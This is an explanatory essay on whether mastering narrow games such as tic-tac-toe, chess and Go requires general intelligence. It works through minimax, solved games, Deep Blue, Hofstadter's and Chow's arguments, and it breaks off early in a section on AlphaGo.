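# Does mastering a narrow game such as tic-tac-toe or Go require general AI?

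## What the question asks, and the case of tic-tac-toe

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go and most other board games that people play seriously. Before any program could do that, some thinkers expected it to require general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and act well in a very wide range of domains. The programs that won did not have it. People still dispute how much follows from their success, because we can ask of every other task whether doing it very well requires a mind that could do nearly everything.

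Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher known for his early writing on the dangers of AI, considers an extreme version of the question in "General intelligence", an essay written for the explanatory website Arbital and now on the LessWrong wiki. An imagined speaker in the essay cannot believe that anyone could solve tic-tac-toe without an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. The speaker concludes that nobody can safely build even a tic-tac-toe program before working out how to make AI safe in general. The reply is that "sometimes there really are specialized ways of doing things". Some people had seriously predicted that Go would require general intelligence, but programs without it came to play better than any human, so a game as small as tic-tac-toe can hardly need it.

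Yudkowsky presents this as a straw position at one extreme. He puts an equally imaginary sceptic at the other, who doubts that skill at driving blue cars has much to do with skill at driving red ones. The views people actually defend lie somewhere between. Tic-tac-toe is still worth working through because it is small enough that a reader can check most claims about it with pencil and paper, and because some of the reasons it needs no general intelligence do not carry over to chess or Go.

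### General, narrow and specialised

Yudkowsky's notion of general intelligence starts from a comparison between species. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can study both structures and design a dam with a honeycomb inside it. General intelligence, in this sense, is the ability to learn and act well in a very wide range of domains, including ones that neither evolution nor a programmer prepared the learner for.

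General intelligence is a loose concept. It comes in degrees, and even people find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is the simpler problem by any objective standard. It doesn't require human-level ability, since a system might learn a great many things and do most of them worse than a person. It also differs from IQ, which measures differences among people, while the contrast here is between people and chimpanzees. Some problems may be beyond any general intelligence; reversing a well-designed cryptographic hash, for example, may be impossible for any mind that fits inside the universe. Some researchers have proposed formal measures, but the rough concept is enough for the argument about games.

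A narrow system is a program that is competent only at one task or a small family of tasks. A specialised algorithm is a procedure that exploits the structure of one kind of problem and does not carry over to most others. A narrow system can use algorithms that are not specialised. For example, a chess program may be able to play only chess even though some of its algorithms would also work for other games.

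Nim is about the clearest example of a specialised algorithm. Players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton showed in 1901 how to play it perfectly. The player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that leaves every count even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd count, so the winning move takes two objects from the pile of 3. A child can follow this rule and beat any opponent who does not know it, but the rule is no help at chess.

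### What "requires" could mean

The claim that a game requires general AI may be about the program that plays it, whoever makes the program, or the methods used to make it. Different evidence is relevant to each version of the claim.

Read as a claim about the program, the statement means that only a system with general intelligence can do the task well. The imagined speaker in Yudkowsky's essay makes this necessity claim about tic-tac-toe. A single program that plays a game extremely well and can do nothing else would refute the claim for that game.

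The claim about makers is that only generally intelligent beings could produce a good player. This fits the record so far, since every game program was produced by humans or by software that humans built. But the same is true of mousetraps and pocket calculators, so the observation hardly distinguishes one task from another. General intelligence may not even be strictly necessary to produce a narrow skill, since natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced the bee's very competent building. The maker matters more when it is itself an AI, because a laboratory that needs a general system to design a narrow one has to build the general system first, whatever the narrow one can do.

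Even if a champion program can only play its game, the methods used to build it might also produce systems for everything else. The program would then be harmless and limited in itself, but a sign that general AI was close. Computer scientists call a task AI-complete if the methods that produce a system able to do it would also produce systems for any task requiring intelligence. A single narrow program does not refute the claim that its methods are general. Testing that claim requires looking at how people built the program and what else the same methods can produce.

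### Working out a position by hand

In tic-tac-toe, or noughts and crosses, X and O take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, X goes first, and three in a row wins. Suppose the board looks like this after six moves, with numbers marking the empty squares. It is X's turn.

```
 X | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | X
---+---+---
 7 | X | O
```

X loses by playing at 4, even though the move puts two Xs in the left-hand column and threatens to complete it at 7. Someone with no feel for the game can see why by listing every way play can continue and scoring each ending from X's side: +1 if X wins, 0 for a draw, −1 if O wins. With three squares empty, there are six continuations.

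| X plays | O replies | X finishes | Result | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | draw | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | X completes the left column | +1 |
| 4 | 7 | – | O completes a diagonal | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | X completes the left column | +1 |
| 2 | 7 | – | O completes a diagonal | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | draw | 0 |

We can now work backwards. After X plays 7, O has one reply that draws and one that loses. O takes the draw, so the move at 7 is worth 0. After X plays 4, O can win at once at 7, so the move at 4 is worth −1. The possibility that O might play 2 instead doesn't change that value. The move at 2 is worth −1 for the same reason. X therefore plays 7, which has the largest of the three values, and draws.

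This procedure is called minimax because one player maximises the score and the other minimises it. It works out values from the end of the game back to the current position. Minimax is the simplest form of tree search, which chooses a move by examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes V(p) for the value of a position p to the player whose turn it is. If the game is over at p, V(p) is the final score. If not, V(p) is the largest value of −V(p·m) over the legal moves m, where p·m is the position after the move m. The minus sign is there because one player's gain is the other's loss. The rule doesn't refer to corners, threats or traps. To follow it, a program needs to identify legal moves, detect when a game has ended, and compare two numbers.

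It can skip some of the work. Once it has found that X can secure a draw by playing 7, and that O can win in reply to 4, it need not examine O's other reply to 4, because 4 is already worse for X than 7. The same is true of 2, so examining four of the six lines is enough. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning, and it always returns the same value as the full calculation. If every position offers b moves and the game lasts d moves, full enumeration visits on the order of b^d positions, while pruning with the best moves examined first visits about b^(d/2), the square root of that number. The reduction hardly matters for tic-tac-toe, but solving the larger games would be hopeless without it.

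In principle, minimax can solve tic-tac-toe, chess, Go and any other finite game in which two players take turns, both see the whole position and nothing depends on chance. But this breadth is not general intelligence, because minimax learns nothing and someone has to give it the exact rules.

### How small the game is

Each of the nine squares can hold an X, an O or nothing, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the grid. Most of these cannot arise, because the players alternate and stop when somebody wins. Legal play from the empty board reaches 5,478 positions. Many of these are rotations or mirror images of one another, which call for the same strategy, and counting all such copies as one leaves 765. In a discussion under Gustafson's *Visualizing the game graphs of Tic-Tac-Toe-like games*, Vitaliy Kaurov breaks the 765 down by the number of moves made: 1 empty board, then 3 positions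 (a mark in a corner, on an edge or in the centre), then 12, 38, 108, 174, 204, 153, 57 and 15. There are 255,168 complete games, counted as sequences of moves, which is many times the number of positions because different orders of play can lead to the same board.

Of the 765 positions, 138 are endings. A table with one good move for each of the other 627 is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Each move is a digit from 1 to 9, so the list of moves would fit on a sheet of paper. Somebody has to compute the table first, either with minimax or by thinking through the positions. After that, playing only requires finding the row that matches the board, without reasoning or looking ahead.

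In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie built something close to this table out of matchboxes and called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It always moved first and used 304 boxes, one for each distinct position in which it would have a real choice. The counts above give the same total: 1 empty board, 12 positions after two moves, 108 after four, and 183 after six (204 less the 21 in which O has already won). The ninth move needs no box because only one square is left.

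Each box held beads whose colours stood for squares on the board. To make a move, Michie found the box for the current position, shook it, and played on the square whose colour came out. At the start, each box held equal numbers of beads for every available move, so MENACE played at random. After each game, he adjusted every box he had used. He put the bead back with three more of the same colour after a win, put it back with one more after a draw, and kept it out after a loss. Moves that tended to lead to losses became rarer, and the machine improved until it regularly drew against Michie.

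Unlike the printed table or minimax, MENACE learned, and its rule of reward and penalty reappears in far more elaborate forms in programs written much later. But MENACE was still extremely narrow. Learning about one position did not change the box for any other position, however similar, and no amount of play would have taught it Connect Four.

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model directly write every number in a small neural network that plays tic-tac-toe. The network never trained on a game and does not look ahead when it plays. Some of its units detect facts about a candidate move, such as whether it completes a line or makes a fork, which is two threats at once. Each fact has at least a hundred times the weight of the next most urgent one, so no combination of minor advantages can outweigh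 it. These priorities pick the wrong move in about 18 of every thousand positions, and a short list of exceptions corrects those. The resulting network plays correctly at every reachable position. The language model that made it has wide abilities, which matters for the claim about makers, but the network itself is fixed and plays only tic-tac-toe.

The same construction did much worse on two chess endings with very few pieces. The networks succeeded at the immediate tactic in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases, but in only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent when they had to carry out a whole plan against resistance. A network with one stored entry for every position handles those endings too. The first networks therefore failed for lack of compact rules, which a large enough table can always replace if someone can compute and store it.

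### Nothing left to gain

Minimax gives the empty board a value of 0, which means that either side can force a draw, so neither can force a win. A draw is therefore the best result any player can get against an opponent who consults the 627-entry table, whether that player is a beginner who has learned the usual advice, a chess grandmaster or a superintelligence.

Real opponents make mistakes, however, and some ways of playing invite more of them. X can open in a corner, in the centre or on an edge, and minimax rates all three at 0. But a corner opening leaves O only one safe reply out of eight, the centre, whereas the other two openings leave four each. A player who wants to beat a careless opponent should therefore start in the corner, though minimax alone gives no reason to. Choosing an opening this way still requires only counting safe replies. Knowledge of people would help a player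 guess which mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make, or distract him, so Yudkowsky's speaker talks about "logical" tic-tac-toe, which includes only the moves on the board.

On that understanding, the necessity claim is false for tic-tac-toe, because a machine made of matchboxes can master the game. The claim about methods is also false, because nobody could build a general reasoner from the table, the beads or the hand-set circuit. The makers had general intelligence, or something approaching it, but they needed very little of it to build these systems.

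### What it means to solve a game

All this works because tic-tac-toe is a solved game, meaning that people know its outcome under perfect play. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in a finite game of this kind, with two players, open information and no dice, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Chess therefore also has a definite outcome under perfect play, though nobody knows what it is.

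Researchers distinguish three grades of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the starting position but may not show how to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to join a pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. Then the first player could place a stone anywhere, pretend to be second from there on, and use that strategy to win, which is a contradiction. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof does not identify any of its moves.

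A weak solution gives the game's value and a strategy that secures it from the start against any replies. A strong solution gives the value and a best move for every position that legal play can reach. Unlike a strong solution, a weak one may fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Takizawa points out that a strategy that guarantees a draw is still a valid weak solution even if it misses a win after the opponent blunders.

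The table shows the scale for six games. The count for Connect Four is exact and comes from *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025). The estimate for Othello comes from *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023). The figures for checkers and Go come from *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022), and the figure for chess comes from *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026), which reports a quarrel about the subject.

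| Game | Positions | Solution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | strong | draw |
| Connect Four (7 × 6) | 4,531,985,219,092 | strong | first player wins |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10^20 | weak | draw |
| Othello (8 × 8) | about 10^28 | weak | draw |
| Chess | about 4.6 × 10^44 | none | unknown |
| Go (19 × 19) | up to 3^361, or about 10^172 | none | unknown |

The tic-tac-toe approach can be scaled up to Connect Four, in which players drop discs into upright columns and try to line up four. James Allen and Victor Allis solved the game independently in 1988 and published their solutions 15 days apart. Böck later produced a full table of the game, which had seemed out of reach for decades, in 47 hours on a single processor core. His program first generated all the positions, disc by disc, up to the full board of 42, then worked back from the end and labelled each one as won,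 drawn or lost. A compact encoding that handles whole sets of positions at once kept the table down to 89.6 gigabytes. Of the seven possible first moves, only the centre column wins, while two draw and four lose. The table applies the matchbox idea to several trillion positions instead of a few hundred, and its larger size doesn't make it more intelligent.

Nobody has such a table for checkers. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, after what Epstein says was 16 years of work. They searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in a database, which held the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. The program that plays from this proof cannot lose, but Epstein remarks that its only explanation for why another move is wrong would be that a better one exists.

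Takizawa's solution of Othello shows most clearly why a weak solution takes so much less computation than a strong one. A proof that a player can hold the draw needs only one adequate move at each of that player's turns, though it has to cover every reply by the opponent. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares and picked out 2,587 that would make the starting position a draw if their values came out as predicted. He broke these down into some 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched each one on a computer cluster with a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program. The results confirmed the predictions. In all, Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one for every six or seven billion in the game. Takizawa describes the result as only just a weak solution, because after the first part of a game the player has to run Edax again,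 and some of those calculations are long.

Go is much harder to solve than tic-tac-toe. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, report a program that solves the five-by-five board in 16 minutes, where the previous best took more than five hours. Computer proofs now cover many boards of up to 30 points, but the standard board has 361. They also show that the result can depend heavily on a detail of the rules. On a four-by-seven board, the first player wins all 28 points under the simple rule against repetition that earlier solvers used. The margin falls to 12 if the rules instead forbid repeating any earlier arrangement of the whole board, as the written Chinese rules do.

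### Solving a game and winning at it

Public arguments about games often confuse solving a game with superhuman play, which is reliably better than the play of the best humans but may still be far from perfect. A dispute between Elon Musk and the website Chess.com in early September 2026 centered on this confusion and a second one, about what has to be counted.

By Gomez's account, Musk wrote on X that very few moves in chess are "not utterly stupid" and that the game would be fully solved one day. Chess.com answered: "Skill issue." Musk replied that chess was hard for humans but not for computers, and that it would be solved "like checkers". The website objected that possible chess games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 40 orders of magnitude and that a solver would have to map all of them. Musk called this an idiotic metric and said that legal positions were the thing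 to count, and that these were some 40 orders of magnitude fewer than the atoms. As Gomez notes, the two sides were counting different things: about 10^120 games in one case, about 4.6 × 10^44 positions in the other. (With 10^80 atoms, the usual estimate, Musk's gap is nearer 35 orders of magnitude.)

Musk had the stronger argument about counting, because solving a game doesn't require mapping every way it can be played. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a solver needs to know only about 765 positions. Othello has an estimated 10^58 games and 10^28 positions, and Takizawa's search visited a tiny fraction of those positions. But checkers is a poor example of a "fully" solved game, since its solution is only weak, and chess has more than 10^16 times as many positions as Othello. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved, but that faster computers may not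 be enough without theoretical breakthroughs.

The remark that chess is not hard for computers is true if it means beating people, but not if it means solving the game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, normally looked six to eight moves ahead, which is far short of the end of the game from an opening position. Its successors are much stronger, but nobody knows whether White wins with perfect play. In checkers, too, Schaeffer's program Chinook won a contest against a human world champion years before the proof that solved the game was finished. Solving a game does not always produce a superhuman player, since any careful adult can match the perfect tic-tac-toe table.

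*Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, in the same exchange, Musk predicted that a superintelligence would find ways to "solve and compress" beyond human understanding. That may happen, but it would only show what it takes to find a solution of chess. A program that played from the solution would need no more intelligence than the matchboxes did. For now, no table of chess or Go exists, and no search from the opening reaches the end of the game. A player has to judge unfinished positions without knowing how they will turn out, and many people thought only a general mind could do that.

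## Why strong chess and Go were expected to need a general mind

Until the middle of the twentieth century, every good chess player was a person, and usually an intelligent one. When engineers began to ask what the new electronic computers could do besides arithmetic, chess was an obvious thing to try. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the American founder of information theory, argued that chess was a good place to start because it has exact rules and an exact goal, is neither trivial nor too hard, and has separate squares and turns that suit a digital machine. He also had a philosophical reason. People generally thought that skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their definition of thinking.

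Shannon did not think that a chess machine would need general intelligence, but he hoped that its methods would spread to other problems, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and orchestrating a melody. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, made a stronger claim in 1958. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. In their view, the builders would have learned how intelligence works even if the machine could only play chess. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years (Lowry 2021, *When Moore’s Law Killed Chess*), but it took forty.

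### Judging a position without seeing the end

Shannon calculated that a machine following a million lines of play per second to the end of the game would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating which side had the better position. His example formula subtracts Black's count from White's for each item below, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results.

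| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

The king has a huge weight because checkmate has to outweigh everything else. Suppose White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, and has five fewer legal moves, with everything else equal. The total is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which slightly favours White. Programmers call such a formula an evaluation function, and minimax uses its estimates as if they were final scores.

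Shannon also distinguished two kinds of search. A type A program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while a type B program follows only the promising moves, as people do. In 1938, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess players to think aloud. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that de Groot found grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but went straight to the good ones. Shannon and other early programmers therefore preferred type B, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*.

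It was therefore reasonable to think that a champion would need judgement. If strong players are strong because they understand the game well enough to know which moves to ignore, a machine without that understanding should face more possibilities than it can examine.

### Hofstadter's prediction

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about minds, formal systems and self-reference. His speculative answer was no. Some programs might beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Such a program might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

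The same passage contains his reason. Real intelligence, he thought, depends on an ability to survey one's own activity from outside, or to "jump out of the system", at least roughly as well as people can. A chess player does this when he stops calculating and notices that his opponent always goes wrong in a certain kind of position. Hofstadter thought that nobody could contain a program once it had this ability. His argument can be laid out in three premises:

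1. Beating everyone at chess takes real intelligence.
2. Real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside the system.
3. A program with that ability will not stay confined to chess.

It follows that any program able to beat everyone at chess will be generally intelligent, which is the necessity claim for chess.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, made the same connection but predicted the opposite. In 1989, after beating a predecessor of Deep Blue, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He thought that was impossible, so he expected that no computer would become champion.

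### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. In *Deep Blue*, three of its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describe a machine designed to search chess positions. One processor examined the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to 29 others, which searched a little further and passed theirs to 480 custom chess chips. Each chip could examine at least two million positions per second, and the whole machine averaged 126 million per second on its longer searches in the rematch. In three minutes it could typically search every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting both players' moves and skipping only what alpha-beta pruning can safely leave out. It searched forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much deeper.

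The chips also contained the evaluation function, a distant descendant of Shannon's formula with more than 8,000 features. A fast part added up the values of the pieces and their squares in one clock cycle. A slower part scanned the board column by column for features such as trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety, and the machine skipped it when the fast part's rough estimate was good enough. After the 1996 defeat, the team judged the search acceptable and spent most of its time on the evaluation, adding features to correct specific faults seen against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

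"Brute force" only partly describes how a good chess machine plays. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) pointed out in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that the number of possible lines grows too fast to enumerate them all, so a good chess machine has to use knowledge about chess. But people had supplied that knowledge, and it was only about chess.

Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction, because Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone and had no capacity for learning or abstraction. It couldn't even have answered "What is checkmate?" But Davis also thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping outside the game, finding the machine's weakness and exploiting it.

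The rematch was a fair test of how much that ability helped. By Hoekenga's account, Kasparov again planned to play in an "anticomputer" style. In the second game he offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it as chess computers usually did. Deep Blue declined it and kept up its attack, and Kasparov resigned a game that spectators on the internet later showed he could have drawn. After three draws, he lost the sixth game in 19 moves. Seeing the machine from outside had helped him once, but the engineers could do it too, and they had studied its losses and changed its design before the rematch.

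Hofstadter's first premise failed. Deep Blue beat the champion without any ability to step outside the system, so the match did not test whether real intelligence depends on that ability, or whether a program that had it would turn from chess to poetry. Deep Blue's two wins, one loss and three draws would be thin evidence that a machine could beat everyone, but later chess programs, which were just as narrow, removed the doubt.

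### Did the standard move?

Hofstadter had begun to change his mind before the rematch. In the early 1980s, according to UC Santa Cruz (1996), he had speculated that a program would need full human intelligence and even consciousness to become chess champion or to compose deep and original music. After Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, he told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He now placed music and literature well above chess. In a later interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he dismissed Deep Blue because we learned nothing from it about how people play.

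Some critics see this as a familiar evasion, in which a task counts as a mark of intelligence only until a machine can do it. Public opinion about chess shifted quickly. *Newsweek* had billed the 1997 match as "the brain's last stand". Five years later, ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) quoted a New York Times article that called programming a computer to play such games a "relative snap".

The usual reply is that people learned something about the task. Hofstadter reasonably dropped a belief about chess when he met a counterexample. The reply is more convincing if someone can also explain which features of chess let a machine play it without understanding. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", tried to explain this. In a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that chess takes "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others"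 and that programs replace understanding with large amounts of computation. Elsewhere, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* records, he said that they rely on the limited branching of the tree of chess moves. This explanation can be tested because it implies that the same methods should do badly at a game with many more moves per turn, as they did at Go.

The critics still have a point about the predictions. If it took a narrow program winning at chess to show people that the game didn't require general intelligence, their earlier confidence that it did was not very reliable, and similar confidence about the next task deserves some suspicion.

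Van Gelder tried to avoid the quarrel over whether Deep Blue was intelligent by granting it real intelligence in only one "formal" domain, where every option is well defined and nothing outside the board matters. He thought machines lacked common sense and might take centuries to acquire it, a guess that now looks far too cautious. Whether or not he was right to call Deep Blue intelligent, the claim that strong chess requires a general mind is about breadth, and he noted that Deep Blue could not even play checkers.

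### The expectation moves to Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player can capture a group by surrounding it. The aim is to enclose more territory than the opponent. Less than three months after Deep Blue's victory, the journalist George Johnson explained why computers were so bad at Go in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997). The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told him that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans, and that a reasonably intelligent person who learned Go could beat every existing program within a few months. Johnson wrote that victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI "is truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

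One of the two technical reasons for this pessimism was the branching factor, the average number of legal moves per turn, which is about 35 in chess and 200 in Go. Four moves can therefore be played in about 1.5 million possible sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. For a search 14 moves deep, good pruning leaves about 60 billion positions in chess, which a machine checking 200 million per second could examine in about five minutes. The same search in Go leaves about ten thousand trillion positions, and Johnson estimated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a single move.

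The other reason was that even this search would hardly have helped, because nobody knew how to write an evaluation function for Go. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but Go stones are all alike and none matters as the king does. Counting territory in the middle of a game is misleading because one stone can turn a large enclosure into a loss. Expert players look at a group and sense whether it is "alive", meaning safe from capture, or "dead", and the answer may depend on a single stone.

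Programmers therefore tried to imitate experts. "You have to make a program play smart like a person," said David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go. He gave the program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic notions such as "attack a weak group". It considered only five or ten moves per turn, which made it a type B program, the kind Shannon had favoured for chess. It was one of the strongest Go programs of its day, but still a weak player.

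The technical argument showed that Deep Blue's approach would not work for Go. The conclusion that Go required a humanlike mind also depended on assuming that fast search with a handwritten formula and human understanding were the only two ways to play well. People had made a similar assumption about chess, that a machine could not win without judging positions as a master does. AlphaGo, a program that had learned to judge positions from examples, beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years into the hundred that Hut had predicted. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut told Johnson afterwards, in an article carried by the Deccan Herald.

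### Chow's ladder of games

Hofstadter's claim was about the champion program itself, while Newell, Shaw and Simon's was about the methods behind it. The American mathematician Timothy Chow offered a way to test claims about methods in *AI-completeness* (2007), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He used "AI-complete", a term he got from his colleague Joe Shipman, for problems whose methods of solution would carry over to every other problem requiring intelligence. Chow notes that this differs from the usual notion in computer science, where a solver for one problem can itself be used to solve another. In his sense, a machine that writes novels need not be able to do mathematics, as long as the people who built it would then know how to build one that can.

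Chow suggested writing great novels as a defensible example of an AI-complete problem and, more controversially, producing first-rate original mathematics as another. He assumed the mathematics example was AI-complete and used it as a standard for judging a series of games.

Chow calls tic-tac-toe demonstrably not AI-complete, because the methods that solve it give no clue about how to build a mathematician. He says the same of Othello, although Othello has real concepts. Beginners soon learn to seize the corners, but few discover mobility, which means keeping many moves available to oneself and few to the opponent. A player who understands mobility can reach a winning position against one who does not after five or six moves each. But programs needed only a few such ideas, combined with search, to beat people at any speed of play.

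Chess was harder to classify in 2007. The logician Harvey Friedman had suggested that a team of grandmasters with days to consider each move could still beat any computer, and that someone might yet find a new idea that would defeat everyone who lacked it. Chow accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Improved Othello programs had shown that close games often end with little room for error on either side, and that the right move often has no intelligible reason behind it except that it works. Complete tables of chess endings with six pieces show a similar pattern. Chow argued that no general concept is likely to override this kind of complexity, so deep calculation should eventually beat human insight. The argument is by analogy, and Chow admits that six pieces are far fewer than the 32 at the start of a game.

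Chow advised anyone who wanted to defend the AI-completeness of a game to give up on chess and argue for Go. The best Go programs were "still hopelessly bad", the techniques that had worked in chess did not seem to suit Go, and its theory was so undeveloped that a decisive new idea seemed much more plausible. At about the same time, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. Chow did not believe that Go was AI-complete either. He conjectured that no two-player strategy game is AI-complete if it is "humanly playable", meaning that its rules are simple enough for a person to follow the course of a game tolerably well.

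Chow himself raised the difficulty that chess and Go are formally harder than theorem-proving, so it may seem odd that they should demand less intelligence. Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. With suitable limits on size, theorem-proving belongs to a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Chess and Go belong to PSPACE, which contains NP and probably much more. But these classes describe exact solutions on ever larger boards, and a champion only needs to beat people on a board of fixed size. Chow ended by inviting readers to refute him by inventing a game that is easy to play and as hard to master as first-rate mathematics.

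Chow's definition doesn't specify how broadly to describe "the methods". The methods behind tic-tac-toe carry over to everything if we describe them as writing a program and testing it, while Deep Blue's carry over to nothing else if we describe them as wiring 8,000 chess features into a chip. His verdicts on tic-tac-toe and Othello hold under any sensible description between these extremes. Go is less clear, because much of the winning program's skill came from learning, which might well be useful elsewhere. The comparison with mathematics has also changed, because AI systems now produce first-rate original results.

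### A champion on a 1995 desktop

Chow also predicted that finishing the work on chess would take no significant new ideas. A recent experiment gives some sense of how much new ideas have contributed to computer chess since Deep Blue, and what kind of ideas they were. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini ran two chess programs on an old desktop with 64 megabytes of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in November 1995 (*Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, 2026). One was Crafty, a strong program from 1996, and the other was an adapted version of Stockfish, the best program today.

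Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 75% against the opponent, and a player with a 400-point lead about 90%. Carlini took the following measurements at one second per move, with margins of error between 34 and 97 points.

| Program | Computer | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | modern desktop | 2614 |
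| Crafty with later improvements | Pentium Pro | 2718 |
| Stockfish, direct port | Pentium Pro | 2496 |
| Stockfish, tuned for the old machine | Pentium Pro | 2846 |

The old program gained 615 points from thirty years of faster hardware and about 720 from thirty years of better programming. Carlini adds the two and credits programming with most of the gain, though "about half" would be safer given the margins of error. A direct match favored programming more heavily, with Stockfish on the Pentium winning 78 games, drawing 17 and losing 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), on the forum TalkChess, discusses a similar contest in which Fruit, a strong program from 2005, had a thousand times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish and still lost badly.

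Carlini estimates that the old desktop, given the several minutes per move of a championship game, would play at about 3300, well above Deep Blue's 2700 or so and Kasparov's rating of just under 2800. He extrapolated this figure from faster games, but the margin is wide enough to allow for considerable error. Deep Blue cost IBM several million dollars, while a machine like Carlini's would have cost perhaps five thousand in 1995. The right program could have beaten the champion without a supercomputer, but it would have been hard to write then, because one of its main parts is a small neural network that evaluates positions, and people trained such networks on computers far faster than any available in 1996.

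Most of the other improvements help a program decide which lines to search deeply and which to drop. Some of these ideas are useful in other board games, but none gave the program any ability outside chess. Carlini says he had language models, which have very broad abilities, write the code for the adapted version. The resulting chess champion runs in 64 megabytes and can only play chess.

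## How AlphaGo and its successors play, and which parts are general

Deep Blue's approach had failed at Go because the game offered too many moves to search and nobody could write an evaluation function for it. AlphaGo, built by Google's London-based AI company DeepMind, handled both problems with neural networks. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples. One of AlphaGo's networks narrows down the moves worth examining, another estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both. According to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs (Plaat, 2026), DeepMind refined existing techniques and found a way to make them work together, rather than inventing any single groundbreaking technique.

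### Two networks

AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that it learned from about 30 million moves in games between human experts until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%.

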